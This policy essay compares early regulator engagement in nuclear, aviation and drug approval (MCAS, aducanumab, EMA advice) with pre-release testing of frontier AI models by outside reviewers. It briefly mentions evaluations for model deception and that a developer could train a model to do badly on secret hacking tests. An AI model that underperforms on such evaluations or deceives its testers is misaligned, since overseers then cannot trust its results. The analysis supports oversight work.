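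NuScale kept the natural circulation, the general layout of the module, the number of fuel assemblies and the pool in which the modules sit in the second version. It could also reuse or revise earlier topical reports, and the staff already understood how the reactor worked. But the core's heat output rose by 56 per cent, from 160 to 250 megawatts. That affects how hot the fuel gets, how the water circulates and how the reactor behaves in an accident, so the staff had to examine the analyses of all three again.

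The first review had also left questions to deal with. The 2023 regulation excluded three issues from its approval, including whether unstable flow could damage the steam generator tubes. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had also been concerned that water with too little boron could reach the core after an accident. Boron absorbs neutrons and helps keep the reactor shut down. The US460 has an added supply of boron for the emergency cooling system.

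The NRC staff took 22 months to review the US460, a little more than half the time they needed for the smaller version. Familiarity with the design probably explains much of the difference, although the NRC was also getting faster generally. But nobody has built the certified 50-megawatt version, so most of the benefit of certifying it has been what the company and the staff learned. A company that expects to raise a reactor's power soon may do better to wait and seek approval for the larger version.

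### Four rules for relying on early findings

These cases suggest four conditions under which a regulator can safely rely on what it found earlier.

**The record should state exactly what the reviewers examined**, including the design version, its limits and the assumptions behind each finding. Anyone can compare the numbered versions of the AP1000's design document, and the NuScale regulation states which questions the NRC had not resolved. By contrast, the FAA's draft review after the Lion Air crash found that an independent reader could not have understood MCAS from its safety assessment. A useful record would have stated that the software could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and that pilots were assumed to respond to a false activation within about four seconds. A reviewer could then have asked about either number when it changed or proved doubtful.

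**When a design changes, developers should have to notify the people who relied on the old version.** FAA flight-test staff knew about the MCAS redesign, but the engineers responsible for the safety analysis and the staff who approved pilot training needed written notice. The duty should also cover new evidence about an unchanged design, such as the shortage of returning water in the AP1000. Developers will be more willing to report if doing so doesn't automatically stop their work, which is an advantage of the procedure at Vogtle. Letting work continue is reasonable only while the product is not in use. A builder can replace part of a reactor that has never run, but an airline should not carry passengers while the FAA decides whether a change is safe.

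**Developers and regulators should agree in advance which changes will trigger another review.** This would probably have helped most with MCAS. If exceeding 0.6 degrees had automatically reopened the safety analysis, nobody would have had to decide whether the redesign was important enough to mention. The AP1000's tests for a minimal increase in risk require more judgement, but they cover changes that nobody foresaw, so regulators need both kinds of limit. Small changes can stay below every threshold and still add up to a different product, so the comparison should always be with the version that reviewers examined, not with the previous revision. The limits should also apply to how a product is used, because extending MCAS to low speeds mattered as much as making it stronger. An AI developer could agree similar limits before training a checkpoint further.

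**Regulators should check the whole product once it has stopped changing.** The FAA handed the last MCAS safety analysis back to Boeing two months before it certified the aircraft, and no one at the FAA had a complete picture of the system. A special committee of the Transportation Department found that the process had not required anyone to assess the safety of the whole aircraft in operation. After the crashes, the FAA appointed an independent team of safety, systems and flight-test experts to evaluate the redesigned MCAS, which now compares readings from two sensors and does not activate repeatedly. A similar team would have been most useful before certification, while there was still enough time to delay it.

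The 777X refusal concerns when such a check can begin. If reviewers start while the flight controls are still changing, they will have to repeat part of it. The regulator therefore needs at least enough time for the check between the final design and the decision, however much work it has done beforehand. Early review can shorten the check by leaving fewer unfamiliar parts, but a schedule with no time for it assumes that every earlier finding still holds.

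Even a thorough final check can miss a mistake, as the NRC did twice with the AP1000's cooling water. So regulators also need the power to reopen a finding after approval, including one they have promised to treat as settled.

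## Regulator independence and the advantage of established firms

A regulator may be reluctant to reopen an early finding even when it has the power to, especially if its staff reached that finding together with the company. The extreme case is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees rather than the public. In the classic theory, established companies achieve this through political pressure and use regulation to keep competitors out. Pre-application engagement could have a similar effect without lobbying, even if the reviewers want to help patients or passengers.

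Reviewers may become invested in a product they helped to shape, which was the European Ombudsman's concern about the EMA. They may also depend on the company for information, and so come to see the product as the company presents it, as the FAA did with MCAS. Repeated private contact can also exclude sceptical colleagues, outside experts and competitors. These problems need different remedies. Bringing in new decision-makers helps if reviewers have become invested in the product, but not if their replacements have to rely on the same incomplete information.

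### Biogen's Alzheimer's drug

Public Citizen's complaint about the FDA and Biogen concerned the drug aducanumab, sold as Aduhelm. It is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 Biogen stopped both of its phase 3 trials because an interim analysis indicated that they would probably fail.

Staff of the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees spent 18 months investigating what happened next. Their report, *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), draws on more than 500,000 pages of documents from Biogen and the FDA. In May 2019 Biogen's head of research, Alfred Sandrock, discussed findings from the stopped trials with Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office, at a conference in Philadelphia. Dunn suggested a formal meeting. At that meeting, in June, Biogen and the FDA agreed to analyse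 the data together, although the FDA described the data as incomplete and "partially discordant". One trial seemed to show a benefit and the other did not.

Over the next year, the FDA and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges, including more than 40 meetings of a joint working group. Nobody knows the full number, because the FDA kept no official record of at least 66 of the calls and emails. According to an FDA reviewer, Biogen kept the records of the working group's meetings and emailed them to the agency.

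The FDA's statisticians took part in the working group at first. In September 2019 one of them told colleagues that the data did not provide substantial evidence that the drug worked. The working group stopped inviting the statisticians from about October, after they had raised concerns.

Biogen completed its application in July 2020. For a meeting of outside advisers that November, the FDA's neuroscience office and Biogen wrote a joint briefing document. The FDA had done this only nine times before, always for cancer drugs. Biogen could read drafts of the agency's responses, and FDA staff wrote one paragraph that they then asked Biogen to move into the company's own section. The statisticians first saw the document two or three days before their comments were due.

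None of the 11 advisers recommended approval. They did not accept that one successful trial could serve as the main evidence. In April 2021 an internal council of FDA experts also responded unfavourably.

Within three weeks, the agency had turned to accelerated approval, which allows it to rely on a surrogate endpoint that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. It chose the reduction in amyloid plaque as that endpoint. Dunn had told the outside advisers that the FDA was not using amyloid in this way, and the agency had written in its 2018 guidance that there was not enough reliable evidence to do so. The FDA did not consult the outside advisers or the internal council about the new approach. The head of its statistics office opposed any kind of approval, but most senior officials at the deciding meeting were in favour. On 7 June 2021 the agency approved the drug and gave Biogen until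 August 2029 to finish a trial meant to confirm the benefit.

After the year of joint work, the FDA still took 11 months from receiving the complete application to finish its review. That was longer than it usually took for priority medicines under the Program of 2012 and nearly as long as for standard ones.

Three of the outside advisers resigned in protest. Doctors also objected that the FDA had approved the drug for everyone with Alzheimer's disease, though the trials had included only people at an early stage. The agency had suggested this broad wording. Some Biogen staff worried that it went beyond the evidence, but an internal document recorded "NO plan to push back". The FDA narrowed the wording a month after the approval, at Biogen's request. So the company, too, found it hard to disagree with its partner, although it also stood to sell more of the drug under the broader wording.

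Aducanumab earned only $3 million in 2021. The EMA's medicines committee recommended against approving it that December, and Biogen withdrew its European application the following April. That month, Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, decided to pay for the drug only for patients in approved studies. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would give up the drug and end the confirmatory trial, so the trial will never show whether aducanumab slows Alzheimer's disease. The company said it wanted to spend the money on other Alzheimer's treatments and that its decision was unrelated to safety or effectiveness.

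### Was the FDA captured?

The FDA finished its internal review eight days before the approval. The review found nothing inappropriate in the agency's contacts with Biogen before the application, given how badly patients needed a treatment. But it found that the collaboration "exceeded the norm in some respects", that the agency had left the dispute with its statisticians unresolved for too long, and that the joint briefing document was a mistake. When the congressional investigators published their findings, the agency told Fortune that frequent contact with companies is part of its job.

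A regulator can meet a company often without analysing data jointly with it. Dunn thought that one of the trials might be "a home run", and the internal review cited this to justify the collaboration. The House committees pointed out that the FDA had agreed to the joint work before anyone had done the analyses needed to judge whether the results were promising. By the time the statisticians objected, their colleagues had already committed to finding a way forward with the company.

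The FDA might have approved the drug without the working group, since it was under pressure from patients who had no treatment that addressed the disease itself. Senior officials from other parts of the agency, including Richard Pazdur of the cancer centre, supported the approval. The surrogate endpoint, amyloid reduction, also had some merit. In September 2022, Biogen and its partner Eisai announced that lecanemab, another drug that clears amyloid, had slowed patients' decline in a large trial, but a similar drug from Roche failed two months later.

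The investigation therefore can't prove that close contact caused the approval. The exclusion of the statisticians is better documented. It didn't require bad motives, because a group that meets several times a week to find a path to approval will naturally find sceptics unhelpful.

### The European inquiry

In July 2019, the month the FDA and Biogen began their joint work, the European Ombudsman published her decision on the EMA's early contacts with companies. Her two-year inquiry had included two meetings with the agency and a public consultation. She recommended that the EMA separate its advisers from its evaluators, and asked it to document and publish its reasons whenever it had to use the same expert for both roles.

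The EMA already had separate staff for advising on medicines and evaluating them, but some of the outside experts who lead its scientific work did both. Most of these experts come from national authorities. The agency defended the arrangement in the European Ombudsman's *Report on the second meeting with the European Medicines Agency* (2019). About two-thirds of the medicines it evaluated in 2018 had received advice, on average two and a half to three times each, and the experts in charge changed from one round to the next. A medicine's eventual evaluator was therefore unlikely to have been its only adviser. The agency also said it would reject an application that followed its advice if scientific developments had since made that advice outdated.

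Even so, the EMA identified one medicine in 2017 and another in 2018 for which both lead evaluators had earlier been advisers. The Ombudsman's minimum of one evaluator without earlier contact would have required a different choice of evaluators in both cases.

Respondents to the consultation also disagreed about whether the EMA should keep its advice secret. Civil society groups and academics wanted the agency to publish it so that outsiders could spot favours, such as exemptions from EMA guidelines. Companies and national authorities replied that publication would reveal commercial secrets to competitors and that developers would stop asking for advice.

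The European Medicines Agency (EMA) first responded in *EMA takes note of the European Ombudsman’s decision on pre-submission activities*, welcoming the Ombudsman's recognition that scientific advice is valuable. The trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials was unimpressed that two years of work had produced only suggestions. But by November the EMA had accepted the main suggestions, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudsman inquiry strengthens transparency and objectivity of EMA's assessment of new medicines* (2019). It agreed to separate advisers from evaluators, keep a log of its advice, and publish the advice once a medicine is on sale.

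Both promises have gaps. The separation applies only "to the greatest extent possible", and the promise to publish does not cover advice on medicines that never reach the market. The EMA's scheme for priority medicines, PRIME, also works against the separation by appointing an evaluator several years earlier than usual to guide the company and get to know the product. The agency said that its normal safeguards still apply, but the scheme makes it harder to find an evaluator with no earlier involvement in the application.

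### Why experienced companies get faster reviews

Even an independent regulator may decide faster for companies it knows. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) covers 766 new drugs submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000, including drugs the agency had not approved, which most earlier researchers left out. After 15 months of review, the FDA had approved over 40 per cent of the drugs from the largest companies but only 15 per cent of those from the smallest.

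They then used duration analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much each factor lengthens or shortens the wait for approval. The method can include drugs not yet approved.

| Difference between companies | Estimated effect on review time |
|---|---|
| Sales of $5.8 billion a year instead of $2.1 billion | 2 months shorter |
| About six more previous applications | 3 months shorter |
| 30 previous applications instead of one | 15 to 18 months shorter |
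| Company had been through a merger | 7 months shorter |

The effects of company size and of the FDA's familiarity with a company cannot be added together, because large companies have usually applied more often. By the study's estimate, familiarity explained between 30 and 55 per cent of large companies' advantage.

Political influence did not seem to explain much of the difference in review times. Carpenter and colleagues found no consistent evidence that reviews were faster for the companies expected to have more influence, which were those that were older, American or spent more on lobbying. Their test of lobbying was weak, however, because they had spending figures only from 1997 onwards and had to assume that the same companies had been influential in earlier decades.

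In *Firm Characteristics and the Speed of FDA Approval*, Olson (1997) also concluded that reviewers were responding to information rather than pressure. Among applications reviewed between 1990 and 1992, companies that were less diversified and spent more heavily on research got faster decisions. Olson thought reviewers treated these characteristics as signs of a good reputation or a good application, which made them less worried about approving a dangerous or ineffective drug.

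These studies make favouritism a less likely explanation, but they can't separate two kinds of learning. By the time a company has applied 20 times, the FDA has learned what to expect from it, and the company has learned what the FDA expects. If reviews are faster because the company files better applications, nobody should object. Either kind of learning could also explain Booz Allen's finding that experienced companies won first-cycle approval more often than newcomers. A researcher could try to separate the two by following regulatory specialists who move from an experienced company to a new one. If the new company's reviews then became as fast as the old one's, most of the advantage would come from knowing how to apply.

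What a regulator learns about companies can give established firms an advantage. In the theory that Carpenter and colleagues tested, a familiar company can get faster approval even if its safety record is slightly worse than average, because reviewers know how far to trust it, while a newcomer with a better product has to wait for them to find out. Pre-application engagement could reduce this disadvantage by letting reviewers get to know a newcomer before it applies, or increase it if established companies get most of the meetings.

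### The advantage of being first

Researchers have also studied whether regulators favour the first product of its kind over later ones. In *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, Carpenter, Zucker and colleagues (2010) examined 1,080 new drugs submitted to the FDA between 1950 and 2006 and later approved. They ranked the drugs for each disease by order of market entry and again used duration analysis. The FDA took longer to review later entrants. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of a drug's rank was associated with a review 3.6 months longer.

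This effect varied with the disease and hardly at all with the company, which suggests that it came from pressure by patients rather than from capture, in which the first companies in a market persuade the regulator to hold up their rivals. Sick people and their advocates press hard for a first treatment and less hard once they have one. AIDS is the usual example. Campaigning for new drugs faded after the FDA approved AZT in 1987, and the agency took longer to review several later drugs that were arguably better.

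Reviewers may also have more to check when a drug has predecessors. Francisco Polidoro Jr. studied 291 drugs approved over 35 years and found that reviews took longer when the FDA knew more about existing drugs for the same condition (UT Austin, 2020). When the FDA knew more, over half of the newer drugs took more than 20 months to review, compared with a fifth when it knew less. Although knowing a company seems to speed up a regulator's reviews, knowing the field can slow them by giving the regulator a higher standard to apply.

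Medical devices show the opposite pattern. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first device of a new kind spent 34 per cent (7.2 months) longer in regulatory approval than later ones. The technology's novelty explained little of the delay, but approval times fell once the FDA had published objective guidelines for that kind of device. It seems that the first company has to work out with the agency what evidence to provide, and later companies benefit from the answer.

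Small companies suffer most from this. According to the Smith School of Business, Stern estimated that the share of companies short of money was 25 to 52 per cent smaller among pioneers than among followers. Reactor and air taxi developers are in much the same position as makers of new devices, because the first applicant of a kind often has to help the regulator work out the rules.

### The price of early advice

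The NRC's review of a typical white paper costs a developer about $32,000 to $48,000 at the full hourly rate, or $15,000 to $22,000 at the reduced rate for advanced reactors. The saving on one review would matter little to a large company, but a developer usually needs many such reviews, and topical reports take far more work.

Kairos's figure of a million dollars a year gives a better idea of the total cost. If four years of engagement shortened its review by three to six months, the company paid about $670,000 to $1.3 million for each month saved. A company that expects to sell dozens of reactors might consider this cheap, but a start-up with one project and little money might not.

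The bill is also hard to predict, which makes it harder to bear. Michelle Catts of GE Hitachi told the NRC conference in 2022 that a company can't know what a meeting will cost because it doesn't know how many NRC staff will attend. The agency's estimates for topical reports also left out the hours it spent deciding whether to accept the reports, and some reviews went well over the estimate. Catts still thought the benefits outweighed the costs, but GE Hitachi is an established supplier that had dealt with the NRC for decades.

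The reduced rate applies to all developers, rich or poor, so it makes early engagement affordable for more companies without changing their relative costs. A 2018 US law also authorised the Department of Energy to give developers grants for part of their NRC fees, including fees for pre-application work. The ADVANCE Act authorised prizes that would cover the fees of the first advanced reactors to be licensed in several categories. The grants could help a small company when it needs the money, but the prizes come only after years of spending, so they are worth most to companies that can afford to wait.

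The Department of Energy's much larger subsidies allowed two new companies, TerraPower and X-energy, to engage early and intensively with the regulator, but also gave them a head start over other newcomers.

### Do the safeguards work?

Published records are the simplest safeguard. The NRC generally requires companies to submit a public version of each white paper with commercial secrets removed, and it often comments on the papers at a public meeting. Competitors can then learn from advice they did not pay for, and critics can see what the staff said. The FDA has much less freedom to publish such records. Carpenter and colleagues noted that the agency could not legally even acknowledge an application it had not yet approved.

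Records also have to be complete. FDA guidance already told staff to document substantive calls with companies, but it didn't define "substantive", and staff failed to archive many of their contacts with Biogen. The congressional committees recommended recording every substantive interaction and setting rules for joint briefing documents. In December 2022 the FDA said it had begun making changes in line with these recommendations, according to Good Morning America. Publicity had already had some effect, since Public Citizen's letters led to the agency's internal review, although the review did not stop the approval.

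The argument for separating advisers from deciders rests more on principle than on evidence. The EMA's change of practice would let researchers compare evaluations from before and after 2019, but no published comparison is known. The aducanumab case offers a partial test, because the FDA had independent reviewers. Its statisticians and outside advisers both identified the weakness in the evidence, but neither group could block the approval, and the agency changed the basis for it without consulting the outside advisers again. Independent reviewers are therefore of limited use unless decision-makers must answer their objections and consult them again when the argument for approval changes.

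Equal access to advice has the best evidence behind it, though that evidence concerns speed and fairness between companies rather than the regulator's independence. Stern's finding suggests that published guidelines shorten reviews, and any company can read a guideline, even if it can't afford meetings. Olson (2000), in *Regulatory Reform and Bureaucratic Responsiveness to Firms*, reported that differences between companies mattered less to FDA review times after user fees began in 1992, which would mean that a general reform can make treatment more equal. But Carpenter and colleagues found almost the same advantage for large companies before and after that year. The results may differ because Olson studied only approved drugs. When Carpenter and colleagues left out unapproved drugs, the estimated advantage of large companies fell by more than half.

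The NRC refuses to choose between a developer's options, which should keep its reviewers from becoming invested in a proposal they later have to judge. The FDA did have to judge its own proposal in the case of aducanumab. When Biogen asked in June 2020 which patients the drug should be for, the agency suggested everyone with Alzheimer's disease, and a year later it approved the drug for that group. No known study tests whether the NRC's rule makes its decisions more independent.

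The rule also disadvantages newcomers, who most need to know which approach is likely to succeed. An established company can rely on its own experience or hire former agency staff. A new NRC procedure encourages staff to be "proactive and helpful" by explaining regulatory pathways and options, according to the NRC page on licensing efficiencies. Explaining an option is different from recommending it, but staff can easily slip from one to the other in a private meeting. If staff give several developers the same explanation, they could publish it as guidance, which would help newcomers without tying the NRC to any one company's design.

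## What outside reviewers of AI models see before release

Reactor, aircraft and medicine companies talk to their regulators early because they will eventually need approval. In the United States, a company can release an AI model without anyone's approval. Outside reviewers can examine the model beforehand only if its developer lets them, and the developer largely decides how long they have.

Governments run two of the main reviewers, the UK's AI Security Institute and a small testing centre in the US Commerce Department. Others are specialised private organisations. METR tests how well models can work without human help, Apollo Research looks for deception, and SecureBio tests for biological capabilities that might be dangerous. Developers summarise the results in system cards, the technical reports they publish with new models.

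### Access windows in 2025 and 2026

Outside reviewers often have about a week to test a model before its release, a period called the access window. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the Substack writer miclchen collected the figures that developers and reviewers have published, using the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and spot-checking its work. The table shows the figures for 2025 and 2026, with approximate business days calculated from the dates. OpenAI makes o3, o4-mini and the GPT models, and Anthropic makes the Claude models.

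| Model and release date | Reviewer | Access or testing time | Business days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work took one week | 5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI's figure) or three weeks (METR's) | 10 to 15 |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | Access from 10 July, three weeks of testing | 15 of testing, up to 20 of access |
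| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK institute | Access from 22 September | 5 at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days from 13 November | 6 |
| | US centre | One week | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days | 3 |
| | US centre | One week | 5 |
| | Apollo Research | First version on 24 January, another on 26 January | 8 at most |
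| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with EU law, calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most serious risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a standard for evaluators from the same year, has a similar figure for substantially new systems. In the table, only METR's access to GPT-5 could have lasted that long, but METR sent OpenAI its preliminary results on 1 August, after about 17 business days. The UK institute's three days with Opus 4.6 were 15 per cent of the EU figure.

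The comparison is a little unfair to developers because the code appeared in July 2025, after the first three releases in the table, and it allows exceptions. But some of the longer figures start from the day a reviewer first got the model, which may have been some time before testing began. Many developers publish no figure, so the table may not represent the whole industry.

Outside testing has sometimes started much earlier. OpenAI began recruiting experts to look for faults in GPT-4 about seven months before its release in March 2023. It gave testers versions of GPT-4o from early March 2024, about two and a half months before launch. But the company did not publish how long individual testers had access. In September 2024, METR got only 12 days with one of OpenAI's o1 models and six with the other. The record is too incomplete to show a trend.

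The figures also stop in April 2026, before the releases of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Outside testing has continued. OpenAI described external attempts to break the safeguards of GPT-6 Astra, and in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic wrote that external tests supported its own assessment of how well the model can do AI research. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November together with Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mowshowitz's review of their system card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), has sections on testing by METR and the UK institute. It is unclear whether reviewers got more time with these newer models than with earlier ones.

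### What reviewers could not do

Apollo Research decided it could not properly assess Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop, so it gave Anthropic no formal assessment. Anthropic released the model anyway and described Apollo's decision in the system card. The NRC, by contrast, denied Oklo's application when the company provided too little information about its reactor.

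Even with four weeks, METR did not assess whether GPT-5 was aligned, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developer intended. It also did not assess misuse, help with making weapons, or the effects of widespread use. METR specialises in other risks, so more time alone would not have filled these gaps. A developer that wants a broad review needs several reviewers, each with enough time.

Reviewers may also run out of time to check a fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking. OpenAI reported that its own external testers had confirmed the fix, but the UK institute could not verify the final version.

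Reviewers are limited by access as well as time. Outside testers of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024 had black-box access, so they could send the model requests and read its answers but not study its inner workings. Reviewers can do more in a week if they also know how the developer trained the model, which safeguards it will have and what the company's own tests found. Those details would also help competitors and hackers, so a developer needs good reason to trust whoever receives them.

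### The US testing agreements

The Commerce Department's AI testing centre is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which until recently was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as the industry's main contact in government for testing. Its job includes making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that could threaten national security.

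NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not require the results to be public and did not cover other leading companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Early in the Trump administration, NIST's AI centre worked informally with the same two companies to test models' ability to hack or help build biological or nuclear weapons, CyberScoop reports.

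In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that they build on earlier voluntary agreements and provide for tests in classified environments. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls the agreements a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

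Like NRC staff commenting on a white paper, the centre can tell a developer about a problem, and a sensible developer will want to know, but its view isn't binding. The NRC's comments carry more weight because the same agency will later decide whether to approve the reactor.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models".

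The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI developers, who would be able to:

- ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure;
- help the government choose those partners.

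An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, while AI companies pushed for 14. Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so a developer that offered the full period would just reach the EU's figure. But 30 days is the maximum, and unless the framework sets a minimum, a developer could offer three days and still take part. The period ends when trusted partners get the model. If the public gets it weeks later, reviewers could keep working until then, provided the developer lets them.

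The question about models under development is the order's closest equivalent to pre-application engagement. The answer would settle only how the government classifies the model, much as the FAA's choice of category did for Joby's air taxi. Joby's experience suggests that such an answer is useful only if it lasts, and a model's classification might not last, because further training could make the model much better at hacking.

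The order covers a narrower range of dangers than the centre's earlier tests. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would apparently fall outside it. The Congressional Research Service lists other possible gaps: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order relies on existing funds.

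The order rules out using these provisions to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Even if the government studies a model for a month and finds something alarming, it cannot use the framework to block the model's release.

It does have other powers. In the same month, the United States temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect barred foreign users, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Congressional Research Service also says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. A developer might reasonably join a voluntary review to make such action less likely. GAO noted similar pressure on reactor developers to engage early with the NRC.

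### A framework that few developers have seen

The White House announced on 3 August that its voluntary AI testing framework was final. Wang (2026) reported that it had not released the document or said how it would measure models or when companies would start using the framework. The document was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026), and no later publication is known.

The White House previewed the framework to a selected group of companies in August but generally left out smaller developers and those that release their models openly, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to ask for the framework to be published, arguing that secrecy favours the largest companies.

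Keeping the hacking tests themselves secret makes sense, because a developer could train its model to do badly on them and a hostile government could learn what worries the United States. But these reasons hardly apply to rules about who may ask for a review, how long it lasts and what happens to the results. Approval times for medical devices fell after the FDA published objective guidelines. A small AI company would have at least as much use for such guidelines, because it may not have a contact in government who can explain the rules.

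### American testers before British ones

The US and UK testers both examined Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 shortly before release. In September 2026 the UK institute lost this access to several new models. According to a Financial Times report cited by IT Pro, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to the institute, although similar American organisations did get it.

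On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to give the UK institute their new models until US agencies had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

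The US government understandably wants to learn about a dangerous ability before any other government does. But testing a model in one country after another takes longer than testing it in all of them at once. If each government needed the EU's 20 business days, two consecutive reviews would take eight weeks instead of the four needed for simultaneous reviews. Governments could also share the work, as the US and Canadian nuclear regulators did on the BWRX-300. An AI developer with a release date a week or two away is unlikely to wait for a second government, so the second reviewer may see the model only after the public does.

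The order of testing also matters because the September request put the better-funded reviewer, the UK institute, second. The US centre has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story in ABC News.

The exclusion seems to have been temporary. The system card for Mythos 5.2 has a section on the UK institute's tests, so the institute apparently saw that model before its release in November. It is not known whether US agencies had to finish first.

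### Who the US testers answer to

The US centre has also had trouble keeping a director. One lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026. Chris Fall took over that month and left about three months later. The head of NIST has been acting director since. These changes came as the White House was giving the centre a larger role in deciding which models are unusually dangerous.

Around the same time, administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports on models while agencies put the June order into effect, according to the Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In August members of Congress began asking why publication had stopped. The reports had not resumed by early November.

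Authority over the centre then shifted towards the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that three of the centre's senior officials would move there and answer to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed the officials' move on coordination problems with Lutnick's department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

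If the October report is right, Cairncross helps oversee the American testers, and his office also asked companies to keep models from the British testers. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closer ties could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, since an office that raised the centre's standing would also gain more influence over it.

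Staff at the US centre might be impartial about a model and still answer to officials who want American companies to release models quickly. The FDA's priority vouchers raised a similar worry. Rotating reviewers would not help with this problem, which differs from the European Ombudsman's concern about the EMA's experts.

There is no known case of the White House changing one of the centre's findings, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice one while the centre publishes no reports. Developers can publish parts of its findings in their system cards, but they choose what to include.

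### No application to prepare for

Early access cannot shorten a formal review where there is no application to review. A reactor developer that engages early may wait fewer months for a licence, but an AI developer can release its model as soon as it is ready without giving reviewers any access. Early access can still make a review more thorough. It could also save time for a developer that has already decided to wait for outside testers, but it cannot by itself give other developers a reason to take part.

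The lack of an application also changes what happens when reviewers need more time. An NRC reviewer can ask for missing data, and the company has to answer or risk a denial. The testers of Opus 4.6 had only days before a release date that Anthropic controlled, so the quality of the review suffered when time ran out.

Congress could change this by requiring a review before release. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 (H.R. 6356), which the Congressional Research Service cited in July 2026, would require certain AI models to be evaluated before deployment. As its title suggests, the bill is mainly about discrimination, so it might not require the government centre's tests for weapons or hacking. A discussion draft of another bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, would set out frameworks for transparency and assessment, and for security testing of frontier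 models.

Requiring an evaluation is a weaker control than requiring a licence. Under a licensing law, someone in government would have to decide that the evidence was good enough before a company could release its model. If the law required only an evaluation, a developer could release a model even after the evaluation found serious faults, unless the law also gave someone the power to stop it.

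Some members of Congress have focused on strengthening the existing centre. Senator Ted Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*, argued that more research by the centre would help American developers compete, and that evaluating frontier models would become more important as industries adopted them. By August OpenAI had also urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. That would let it test more models but would not oblige developers to submit them. The White House's voluntary safety accord of September 2026 does not oblige them to either, and by early November the administration had not explained how it would check that companies were keeping their promises.

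## Reviewing training plans and intermediate checkpoints

Few AI developers will give outside reviewers 20 business days with a model that is ready for release. But reviewers could study the training plan and test checkpoints before training ends, then use the last few days for questions they can answer only with the final version. This could make the review more thorough without delaying the release if enough of the early findings still hold for that version.

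### What reviewers could examine at each stage

At an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models before and during training, where appropriate. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, suggests what they could tell the public or their governments before a large training run:

- when training should start and end;
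- how much computing power it will use;
- what the training data contain, such as genetic sequences;
- what abilities the developer expects, and whether they come near a risk threshold;
- how the developer will watch for surprises during training;
- where the data centres are, who owns them and what powers them;
- what protects the model from theft and sabotage;
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long.

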